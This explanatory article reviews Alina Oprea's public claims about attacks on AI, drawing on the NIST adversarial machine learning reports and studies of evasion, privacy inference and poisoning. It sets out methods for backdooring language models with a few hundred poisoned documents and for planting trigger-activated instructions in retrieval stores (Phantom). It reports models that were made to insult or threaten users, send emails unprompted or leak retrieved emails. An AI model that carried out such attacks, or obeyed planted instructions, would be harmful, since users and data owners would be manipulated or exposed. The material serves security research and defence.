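# Alina Oprea's public views on the difficulty of securing AI systems against attack

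## Alina Oprea and what she has said about attacks on AI

Alina Oprea is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. She works on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them. Outside the field, she is known mostly through *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a series of reports from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and voluntary guidance. Since January 2024 she has made three public claims: that most attacks on AI systems are easy to mount, that a few dozen training samples can be enough to poison a model, and that mitigations for generative AI, meaning measures that reduce the chance or harm of an attack without necessarily preventing it, remain hard to develop.

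Oprea's public record on the subject is small. Press accounts mostly draw on one release that NIST issued on 4 January 2024. It also quotes her co-author Apostol Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist, and some of its best-known lines are his.

Oprea took her first degree in Bucharest in 2000 and her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2007, with a thesis on cryptography for storage systems. She then spent nine years as a research scientist at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the security company RSA. There she worked on ways for customers to check that a cloud provider still holds a file intact, and later on detecting intruders through automated analysis of a company's computer logs. She moved to Northeastern in 2016, and from 2017 on she also published on attacks against machine learning itself.

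Much of that work concerns poisoning, which means corrupting the data or process a model learns from. A 2018 paper with Matthew Jagielski and others covered poisoning of models that predict a number, and later papers covered malware detectors and systems that learn by trial and error. She has published as much on privacy, including *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), a twelve-author paper on recovering pieces of a model's training text from its outputs. She spent 2022–23 on sabbatical at Google Research and was general chair of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences.

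Oprea and her students build the kind of attacks she talks about, so she knows first-hand how hard they are. The experience may also bias her view a little, since researchers publish the attacks that worked.

### Where outside data gets in

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Most of the text it handles comes from people its developer has never met, and that text can reach the model during training or fine-tuning, or through retrieval.

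In training, developers collect huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts well. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this stage pre-training and the resulting model a foundation model, because many applications are later built on it. Nobody can read through that much text, so anyone who can put a page on the web has some chance of getting material into the training set.

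Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular use. Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as their example. It was pre-trained on a large amount of low-quality, raw internet text, fine-tuned on a small, carefully written set of ideal answers, and then trained on people's comparisons between answers. A company that fine-tunes a model has often taken it from somebody else. The company's own small data set may contain bad material, or somebody may have secretly tampered with the model before the company received it.

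Retrieval involves no training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents for matches to a user's question and copies the best ones into the model's input, next to the question and the developer's standing instructions. The model then writes its answer from all of this text. For example, a financial assistant asked about a company's operating cash flow would get that company's results announcements.

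A language model receives documents and instructions in one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Someone who can edit a document that the model will read can hide instructions in it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. If the model is an AI agent with access to tools such as a browser or email, it may use them to carry out those instructions.

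The clean-up also depends on where the bad data entered. Deleting a bad document from a retrieval store stops it from shaping later answers, but a model that has already learned from a bad web page doesn't change when the page is deleted.

### The four attack classes of 2024

NIST sorted attacks into four classes in the January 2024 release. An evasion attack changes the input to a deployed model so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, markings added to a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. A poisoning attack happens during training. An attacker might slip many instances of inappropriate language into conversation records, so that a chatbot trained on them treats such language as normal when it talks to customers.

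In a privacy attack, the attacker uses a model's outputs to learn about the model or its training data. In NIST's example, someone asks a chatbot many legitimate questions and uses the answers to infer its weak spots or its sources. In an abuse attack, the attacker puts false information in a source that an AI system then absorbs. NIST gives the example of a legitimate web page that the attacker has compromised.

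*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the edition that the press release announced, already gave "abuse" a second meaning. It defines an abuse violation by the attacker's purpose, which is to turn a generative system to their own ends, such as producing hate speech or code for a cyberattack. An attacker can do this by planting false information on a web page or by typing a cunning prompt straight into a chatbot. The press release's definition leaves out the second method.

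The four classes also overlap, because evasion and poisoning are methods while privacy and abuse describe the attacker's goal. In a 2023 paper, for example, Oprea and her colleagues used poisoning to make private properties of a training set easier to extract, so the attack belongs to both the poisoning and privacy classes.

### The NIST report and its authors

In 2022, Oprea and two NIST staff members, Vassilev and Anoop Singhal, published a magazine article, *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning*, on whether machine learning can be trustworthy. The report followed as a public draft in March 2023 and has since had two full editions.

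| Version | Authors | Main attack classes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, March 2023 | Oprea, Vassilev | Evasion, poisoning, privacy |
| January 2024 | Vassilev, Oprea, Alie Fordyce, Hyrum Anderson | Predictive AI: evasion, poisoning, privacy. Generative AI: the same three and abuse |
| March 2025 | Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Anderson, Xander Davies, Maia Hamin | Predictive AI: unchanged. Generative AI: poisoning and other supply chain attacks, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection |

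The 2023 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* is the version closest to Oprea's own voice. In it, Oprea and Vassilev (2023) state that they contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. The draft replaced one that NIST had issued in 2019, and NIST took comments on the new text until the end of September 2023. The 2023 draft already discussed large language models, mostly as a privacy risk, but had no separate scheme for them.

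The January 2024 edition split the field into predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). Fordyce and Anderson joined as authors from Robust Intelligence, which had become part of Cisco by the next edition. For the 2025 edition, Davies joined from the UK AI Security Institute and Hamin from the US AI Safety Institute. In both editions the authors again describe their contributions as equal, so no sentence in either can be attributed to Oprea alone.

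In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues now classify attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal and, separately, by the method. The four goals are making a system unavailable, making it give wrong output, extracting private information, and misuse. Misuse replaces "abuse" and means getting around limits set by a system's owner. The methods fall into three groups. Supply chain attacks, which include poisoning, reach the model through its data or components. In direct prompting, the attacker types the hostile input, and in indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it in something the model will read. One method can serve several goals, so indirect prompt injection appears under availability, wrong output and privacy. Evasion is no longer a main class for generative systems. The edition also adds a section on agent security and an index that numbers each attack.

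Some public descriptions were outdated or inaccurate. NIST's notice of 24 March 2025 still listed evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse for generative AI, which is the 2024 list with one word changed. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) wrongly described both kinds of prompting attack as putting harmful data into a model's "learning pool". These attacks work through the input to a model that has already been trained, and they normally don't change what it has learned.

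### What Oprea said, and what others said

Oprea's earliest statement on record is also her most quoted. NIST quoted two sentences from her in its release of 4 January 2024. She said that most of the attacks "are fairly easy to mount" and require little knowledge of the system and "limited adversarial capabilities". Her example was poisoning, which an attacker can carry out "by controlling a few dozen training samples", a very small share of the whole set. Her claim about mitigations comes from her talks, not from these two sentences.

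Alina Oprea's Northeastern University page lists several invited talks from 2024. She spoke on privacy risks and mitigations in generative AI at a JP Morgan Chase event in January and at Indiana University in April. In July she gave a keynote, "On the Security and Privacy Risks of Generative AI Systems", at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P). The list ends there, so the absence of later talks, including any keynote at AISec, a workshop on AI and security, is weak evidence that she gave none.

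Oprea also spoke on a panel at Northeastern's campus in Arlington, Virginia, probably on 10 April 2025, with Vassilev and Alvaro Velasquez of the US defence research agency DARPA. Daniel Cohen reported the discussion in *AI Expected to Magnify the Complexity of Cybersecurity Challenges, Experts Say*, an undated article for the university. Cohen quotes the NIST report as describing attacks whose "sophistication and impacts" have been growing. That wording is from the March 2025 edition (the 2024 edition had "potential impact"), so the article must be later than that edition. Northeastern University's *Trustworthy AI Implications in Cybersecurity* (2025) advertised a panel on the same subjects, at the same campus, for 10 April 2025. The notice did not name the speakers, so the match is likely but not certain.

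Oprea's two quoted remarks at the panel were about AI as a tool for defending computer networks, not about chatbots. She said that it raises many false alarms and could become the weakest part of the system it protects. Vassilev, not Oprea, said that AI "changes the economics of the fight for cybersecurity", by making attacks cheaper, and Velasquez warned that a model's good performance does not make it trustworthy.

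The latest entry is a seminar by Oprea, announced for 29 April 2026 and titled "The Way Forward: Towards Trustworthy AI Agents". It fits her recent research. Her Northeastern University staff profile lists 2026 papers on a security architecture for governing agents and on testing web agents against indirect prompt injection.

Beyond these occasions, there is very little public comment from Oprea on the subject, and no substantial interview with her about it from 2024 to 2026 is easy to find. When the 2025 edition came out, Nextgov/FCW went to Vassilev for comment, and he said that attacks currently outnumber and overpower the available mitigations.

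The two statements from January 2024 most easily mistaken for Oprea's are Vassilev's. He said in a NIST release that existing defences "lack robust assurances" that they fully mitigate the risks. He also said that some theoretical problems in securing AI algorithms remain unsolved and that anyone who says otherwise is "selling snake oil". The release's statements that no foolproof defence exists are NIST's own text and are not attributed to anyone.

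Oprea may well agree with all of this, and in one case there is written evidence that she does. In the release, Vassilev warns of attacks that can cause "spectacular failures with dire consequences". The same phrase appears in the introduction to the March 2023 draft, which Oprea co-wrote with Vassilev.

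## The claim that most attacks are easy and need little knowledge

In her statement for NIST, Oprea said that most of the attacks are "fairly easy to mount" and made three separate claims, about the effort, knowledge and capabilities they require. Effort is the skill, time and money an attack takes. Knowledge is what the attacker must know about the model. Capabilities are what the attacker must be able to do, such as sending the model questions or editing its training data.

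An attack can be easy in one respect and demanding in another. An employee with access to a company's training files has a powerful capability but may know nothing about the algorithm. Someone who attacks a public chatbot with elaborate optimisation software needs only an ordinary account, but a good deal of skill.

Oprea gave no figure to support "most". The NIST report is a survey of research, so she was probably talking about the attacks that researchers publish, which differ a good deal from those that criminals carry out.

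### Knowledge and capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and its architecture (the layout of the model). Researchers assume this mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and may know the architecture but not the numbers the model has learned, or may have data similar to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use the same interface as any customer. SC Magazine described the same three levels in the January 2024 edition, so Oprea probably had them in mind.

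The 2025 edition also lists six capabilities. One of them, "label limit", is really a restriction on the attacker.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send inputs and see the answers | Black-box evasion, most privacy attacks |
| Testing data control | Change the inputs a deployed model receives | Evasion, setting off a backdoor |
| Training data control | Add or change training examples | Poisoning |
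| Label limit | Supply examples, but not the labels attached to them | Poisoning with correctly labelled data |
| Model control | Change the model's learned numbers | Poisoning the model directly |
| Source code control | Change the training code or a library it uses | Backdoors, when someone else does the training |

Anyone with an account has query access to a public service. Control of the model or its source code is not a limited capability, since it usually takes a break-in, an insider or a dishonest supplier. Backdoor attacks generally need two capabilities, because the attacker has to plant the behaviour during training and later put the trigger in an input.

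### How attacks work without a view inside the model

A white-box evasion attack uses the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error. The attacker changes the input in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeats this until the model's answer changes. A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient, but can estimate it or use one from another model.

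Estimating the gradient takes repeated queries. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, so the attacker can make many tiny changes to the input and approximate the gradient from how the score changes. When a service returns only the answer, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it in small random steps towards the input they want to disguise, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

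An attacker who uses a substitute model's gradient may not need to query the target. The attacker collects data like the target's, trains the substitute on it, builds the attack against the substitute and then uses it on the real system. Oprea co-wrote *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which studied when this works.

In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained target models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images, and trained the substitutes on 5,900 different images. They never queried the targets. Attacks built on the simpler substitutes transferred best, and they did about as well when the substitute was trained on only a fifth as many images. The researchers concluded that an attacker could beat most of these classifiers with "almost no knowledge of the model", given a small amount of similar data.

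They traced transfer to three properties:

- The target's sensitivity: a model whose error changes sharply with small input changes is easier to fool.
- The match between the gradients: if the two models' gradients point in nearly the same direction, a change that misleads one tends to mislead the other. Demontis and colleagues measured this by the cosine of the angle between them.
- The substitute's stability: if its error changes a lot when it is retrained on a fresh sample of data, the attack may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share.

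One type of target, the random forest, was fragile because it classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, which a tiny change can flip. One test was whether a pixel's brightness was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change the answer.

These results support Oprea's claim that attacks need little knowledge more than her claim that they are easy. The attacker still had to know which features the target used as input, which is easy for images but often not for a fraud detector. Demontis and colleagues wrote that creating attack examples is "not a trivial task". Poisoning was even harder, because the attacker has to work out how each bad example will change the trained model. Training a substitute model has worked outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who used this method to get past the email protection of the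 security company Proofpoint.

### Finding out whose writing trained a model

In a user inference attack, an outsider tries to find out whether a company fine-tuned a language model on a particular person's writing. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if all the training text came from patients with one rare disease. Oprea also co-authored *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023), which presents such an attack.

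The attacker needs a few samples of the person's writing, which don't have to be in the training data. Membership inference, an older type of attack, requires the exact training text. The attacker also needs access to the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to a given text, and a similar model that wasn't trained on that person's writing, such as the public model the company fine-tuned.

For each of the $m$ texts $x^{(i)}$, the attacker compares the probability under the fine-tuned model, $p_\theta$, with the probability under the reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and averages the results:

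$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

If the average is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the company used the person's data. The attacker uses the reference model because any language model assigns high probability to bland, common phrases. Fine-tuning exposes the person by making their style more probable than before.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a small open model. They measured how often the attack scored a random user from the training data above a random user from outside it, so guessing would give 50%. The attack reached 88% on emails from the energy company Enron, 66% on news articles (where each website counted as a user) and 56% on Reddit comments. The Enron set had only 136 senders, so each made up a large share of the data, and emails contain names and signatures. With a single email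 per person, the attack still reached 73%. A model ten times larger was no more vulnerable on the news articles.

The 88% figure overstates the attack's danger to individuals. When Kandpal and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged only 1% of users whose emails were not in the training data, it caught 4.4% of the Enron users whose emails were. When they allowed it to wrongly flag 5%, it caught 28%. Someone trying to find out whether one particular person's emails were used would usually get no reliable answer.

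The attack does need little knowledge and few capabilities, but it relies on probabilities that a chatbot returning only text doesn't reveal. The company can also make the attack harder. In a test with artificial users, cutting each user's share from 100 news articles to five lowered the attack's performance from 77% to almost chance.

### A false web page in 20 minutes

The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain showed in February 2026 how little effort an attack on a chatbot can take. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier (2026) quotes the main passage of Germain's account. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

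Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire. For a while after that, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

The speed suggests that this worked through live search rather than the poisoning of training data described in Schneier's title. Developers take far longer than a day to gather data, train a large model and release it, whereas a search engine can find a new page within hours. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the presenter searched Google for another of Germain's inventions, traffic police who are good at hula-hooping, and the AI summary drew on Germain's website.

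Later events also make it seem that the chatbots relied on search. A Business Insider reporter published a rival page ranking herself first, but it failed. Germain attributed this to several pages, including his BBC article, now repeating his version. When Gizmodo checked later for *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google and ChatGPT no longer presented the ranking as fact, and ChatGPT linked to Germain's page as the source of the false story. The page may still end up in a later training set, but that wouldn't explain the chatbots' answers on the first day.

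This was an abuse attack in the sense used in NIST's 2024 press release, except that Germain owned the page and didn't have to compromise anyone else's. He needed a website, but he didn't need to know how the models work.

He also picked an easy subject. Gizmodo noted that there was virtually no search interest in it, so his page had little competition. Germain expected chatbots to be reliable on subjects like Plato's main ideas, where a huge number of sources agree. But people with something to sell can find neglected subjects too. Germain's other examples included a brand of cannabis sweets that got an AI system to repeat the claim that its products had no side effects, and answers about hair transplant clinics that came from promotional press releases.

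### What real attackers do

Criminals may not bother with an attack even if researchers find it easy. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues said that "Real attackers don't compute gradients" after they looked for some who do and could not identify any.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it by cropping, masking or blurring images. The attackers only partly succeeded, since uncertain cases go to human analysts.

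People have tried equally simple methods against face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later passed the checks with wigs and fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

Similarly, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that watch a computer network for intruders, because outsiders can't see the model and the system isn't built to answer their queries. Blind changes to the traffic are more practical. They need neither knowledge nor queries and are trivial to produce.

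All this counts against the research attacks but not really against Oprea's sentence, because people who blur a logo or put on a wig use little effort and almost no knowledge.

The evidence on access is more of a problem for her claim. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who can reach their models and data. All six types of attack they asked about were possible in at least some cases. But research papers tended to assume that attackers can change more of the training data, and send more queries, than companies allow. Companies generally gave outsiders either access to both queries and outputs or no access.

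Grosse and colleagues recruited survey participants through social media, personal contacts and online groups, so their sample may not be typical. They also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their results are weak evidence about chatbots that read the open web, the kind Germain's trick worked on.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most companies shouldn't pay for models built to resist attack. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training them can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose a normal model has accuracy $A$, a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks, and the resistant model loses $z$ in accuracy. Leaving training costs aside, and if every mistake costs the same, the two options break even when

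$$z = Ap$$

If the company's current model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the company can give up only 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to resist them, so the resistant model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. If it costs 100 times as much, the company can give up about 48 points under the same cost model. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of reach abroad. Their argument is convincing for a low-value system that few people want to attack, but much weaker for a bank. It also concerns what to spend on defence and doesn't show that attacks are hard, since an attack that is rare because nobody gains from it can still be easy.

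Using gradients can sometimes be the easier way to attack a system. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of some attachments and send each to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) made Magika misidentify the type, so that a malicious PDF, for example, would go to a scanner meant for Windows programs. Changing 13 bytes of a file was enough in 90% of cases. This was simpler than hiding the malware from the specialist scanner.

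Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to themselves. They had full knowledge of the model, but this required no special access because Google had published the version Gmail was using. They then helped build a stronger version, which is now in use. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

### Where the claim fits and where it doesn't

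Oprea's claim fits abuse attacks best. Germain needed only a web page, and other attackers need only a chat window. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that correctly refused a request containing a forbidden word, but gave the harmful information when the word was drawn in keyboard characters. The claim also fits simple evasion, as long as the attacker controls the input and can keep trying after a few failures. Optimised evasion is harder against a closed system, unless its owner has published the model.

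Privacy attacks vary most in difficulty. The simplest form of membership inference checks whether the model's error on a record is unusually low, and free software can run such tests. Other methods train thousands of extra models for comparison. One attack that rebuilds a training record assumes that the attacker already has all the other records. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work showing that an attacker cannot recover an exact copy of a model through queries, and that even a copy that behaves the same can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

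Oprea used poisoning as her example of an easy attack, but in the 2025 edition she and her co-authors write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. In the same part, on predictive AI, they also note that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public data used to train models. Her example and the 2025 statement are compatible if the ease of poisoning depends on who can write to the training data. In that case, her example holds for a model that learns from the open web, but a company that trains on its own private records is a much harder target.

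## The warning about poisoned data and generative AI

Oprea said that an attacker can poison a model "by controlling a few dozen training samples", but she didn't cite an experiment, specify the kind of model, or say what the attacker would achieve. Later experiments suggest that a few dozen samples can be enough to poison a model during fine-tuning, but probably not during pre-training.

### How a model learns a backdoor

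Training adjusts a language model after each batch of text so that the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding documents in which a rare phrase, called the trigger, always comes just before nonsense. Training on these documents strengthens the link between the trigger and the nonsense. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the link, and the model still writes normally when the trigger is absent.

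This may be why the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the data. If clean text has little effect on what the model learns about the trigger, adding more of it won't help much.

In a training set of 50,000 examples, 50 poisoned samples make up 0.1%. The same number would be a far smaller share of a web-scale set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Fifty such documents come to 84,000 tokens, or about 0.00003% of the set. To reach 0.1%, an attacker would need roughly 155,000 of them. Researchers studying pre-training had previously assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which made large models look much harder to poison.

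### Curated data and web data

Oprea had made a more reassuring remark nine months before the NIST release. *It doesn't take much to make machine-learning algorithms go awry* (*The Economist*, 8 April 2023) paraphrases her as saying that safety-critical systems usually learn from closed data sets that people curate and label, and that poisoned data would be noticed there.

The two statements are compatible because a few bad samples do harm only if they get past whoever checks the data. A carmaker that pays people to label every road sign has a chance of catching a wrong label. Nobody can check billions of scraped web pages by hand, and NIST said that no foolproof protection exists partly because training sets are so large.

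Attackers can also change pages that developers are likely to collect. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open data set for training language models.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published their study in October 2025. They describe it as the largest set of experiments on pre-training poisoning so far. Xander Davies, one of the main contributors, also co-wrote the 2025 NIST report with Oprea.

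The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. In each case they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. They ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

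To see whether the backdoor worked, they measured the perplexity of the output, which is higher when the text is less predictable. For $n$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the text before it, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. By the end of training, the rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

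Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but they worked about equally well on both. The share of Dolma that an attacker might reach through Wikipedia is more than a thousand times that 0.00016%.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed, perhaps because the model has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments.

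They then trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

In a third experiment, the researchers planted a more dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

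These results support Oprea's general point that a small number of samples can be enough, and they also show that an attacker doesn't need more samples when the training set is larger. But 250 documents is several times "a few dozen", and 100 documents failed, so her number looks too low for pre-training. The harm in the main experiment was also only a nuisance, since the model produced gibberish when someone entered an obscure phrase.

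Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, so they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Earlier research on whether such backdoors survive is inconclusive. They also don't know whether more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent acting maliciously in particular situations, would take more samples. The fixed number of samples may not apply to every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how gibberish and unexpected French in the training data affect a model's performance on clean text, and its subtitle refers to "regime-dependent" scaling, meaning that the relationship changes with the conditions.

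Press coverage made the result sound broader than it was. In the Fortune article *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the same few files affected "the largest models on the market", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far below the hundreds of billions in large commercial models. Nolan did report the researchers' caution that the gibberish attack is unlikely to pose much risk to the most advanced models. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the study's authors, told her that he worried more about a model that drops its safety training when given certain words, or one that is less helpful to a particular group of people. The second would be hard to detect because the model would still answer.

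### The argument of the 2024 keynotes

Oprea's 2024 keynotes were about what happens after pre-training. She gave one at EuroS&P in July and later gave another with the same title at AISec in Salt Lake City. Her Northeastern page doesn't list the AISec talk, but the programme on AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) lists it as the first keynote on 18 October.

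Her abstract starts with the cost of training AI models. Models have grown to hundreds of billions of parameters, and training one from scratch has become infeasible, so developers typically adapt a pre-trained model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to outside documents. Oprea asks whether these complex arrangements create new security and privacy risks for users. Both methods bring in data from a new source, and a developer who trusts the original model may know little about that data.

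She planned to discuss a new privacy attack on fine-tuned models, probably the user inference attack. She also planned to discuss an attack unnamed in the abstract, "a new poisoning attack" on retrieval-augmented generation.

This attack was almost certainly Phantom, which Oprea's group had released in May 2024. No public slides confirm it, as AISec links slides for another keynote speaker but not for Oprea. However, Phantom is the only poisoning attack on RAG in her publication list, and she was teaching the subject that week. The web page for her course on trustworthy generative AI, *CS 4973 / CS 6983* (Oprea, 2024), lists a class on RAG poisoning for 15 October, with the Phantom paper among the readings.

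### Phantom: one document in the store

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker plants a single document in the store that a RAG system searches. The document has no effect until a user's question contains a trigger, which can be an ordinary word such as a brand name. The system then retrieves the document, and the instructions inside it steer the model's answer.

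Chaudhari and colleagues call Phantom backdoor poisoning because the model's behaviour depends on a trigger, but the attacker doesn't alter the model's training. The attack is close to what the 2025 NIST report calls indirect prompt injection. Phantom therefore supports Oprea's keynote argument that retrieval adds risk, but it doesn't test her claim about training samples.

The attacker first has to get the document retrieved at the right moment. RAG software converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and picks the passages most similar to the question. The planted passage $p$ should be similar to questions that contain the trigger $t$ and dissimilar to all others. For $n$ sample questions $q_j$ without the trigger, the attacker looks for wording that makes this quantity as low as possible:

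$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\text{sim}(p,\,q_j) - \text{sim}(p,\,q_j \oplus t)\right]$$

Here $q_j \oplus t$ is the same question with the trigger added. Repeating the trigger many times in the document didn't work, because the software never retrieved that document.

The rest of the passage is aimed at the language model. A plain command was enough for some goals and models, but others needed extra text, found by automated search, to overcome the model's training. Chaudhari and colleagues ran their main tests on four small open models, with 25 questions per trigger and three repeats.

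| Attacker's goal | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | All four | 67–100% |
| Give a hostile opinion of a brand or person | All four | 80–96% |
| Use an email tool without being asked | Llama 3 8B | 64% |
| Insult the user | Vicuna 7B | 52% |
| Threaten the user | Llama 3 8B | 28% |

The refusal figures make the attack look stronger than it was. Without the attack, the models declined to answer between 7% and 57% of the time, and in the weakest case the attack raised the rate only from 57% to 67%. The results for hostile opinions are more convincing, because the models never gave such answers without the planted document.

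In most of these tests, the attacker knew which models the system used. Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about files on a user's own computer, without knowing how its search component worked. One planted document made the program disparage the Xbox, and another made it print the emails it had retrieved. Each demonstration used one trigger. The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA.

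An attacker still has to get the document into the store. Chaudhari and colleagues consider this relatively easy on a personal computer, where a file can arrive by email, or when a system draws on public websites. It would be harder in a company that controls who can add documents.

### A few dozen samples in fine-tuning

The most direct support for Oprea's number comes from her own group. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues poisoned a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with 25 samples, or 0.25%. They presented the work at ACM CCS, a leading security conference.

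The study concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The poisoned samples were product-review summaries that recommended a made-up shopping brand called Gibble. The attack used no trigger phrase, because the task itself set off the behaviour. The poisoned teacher, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and never in other tasks. A student with 2 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's answers, promoted it in 76.9% of its summaries.

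Chaudhari and colleagues present this as evidence that distillation amplifies the bias, but the difference is small. The margins on the two figures are 9.8 and 7.2 percentage points, so their ranges overlap. The effect was much clearer when the researchers used 50 samples spread over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had seen during this training, the teacher advertised Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%.

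The study also qualifies what Oprea told The Economist. People write and check much of the data for fine-tuning, but Chaudhari and colleagues argue that an attacker could bribe some of the contractors who supply it. Thousands of people may do this work remotely with little supervision, and a slightly slanted answer can look like a difference in style. Oprea was talking in 2023 about curated datasets for safety-critical systems, where checks may be stricter, but human involvement alone doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice poisoned data.

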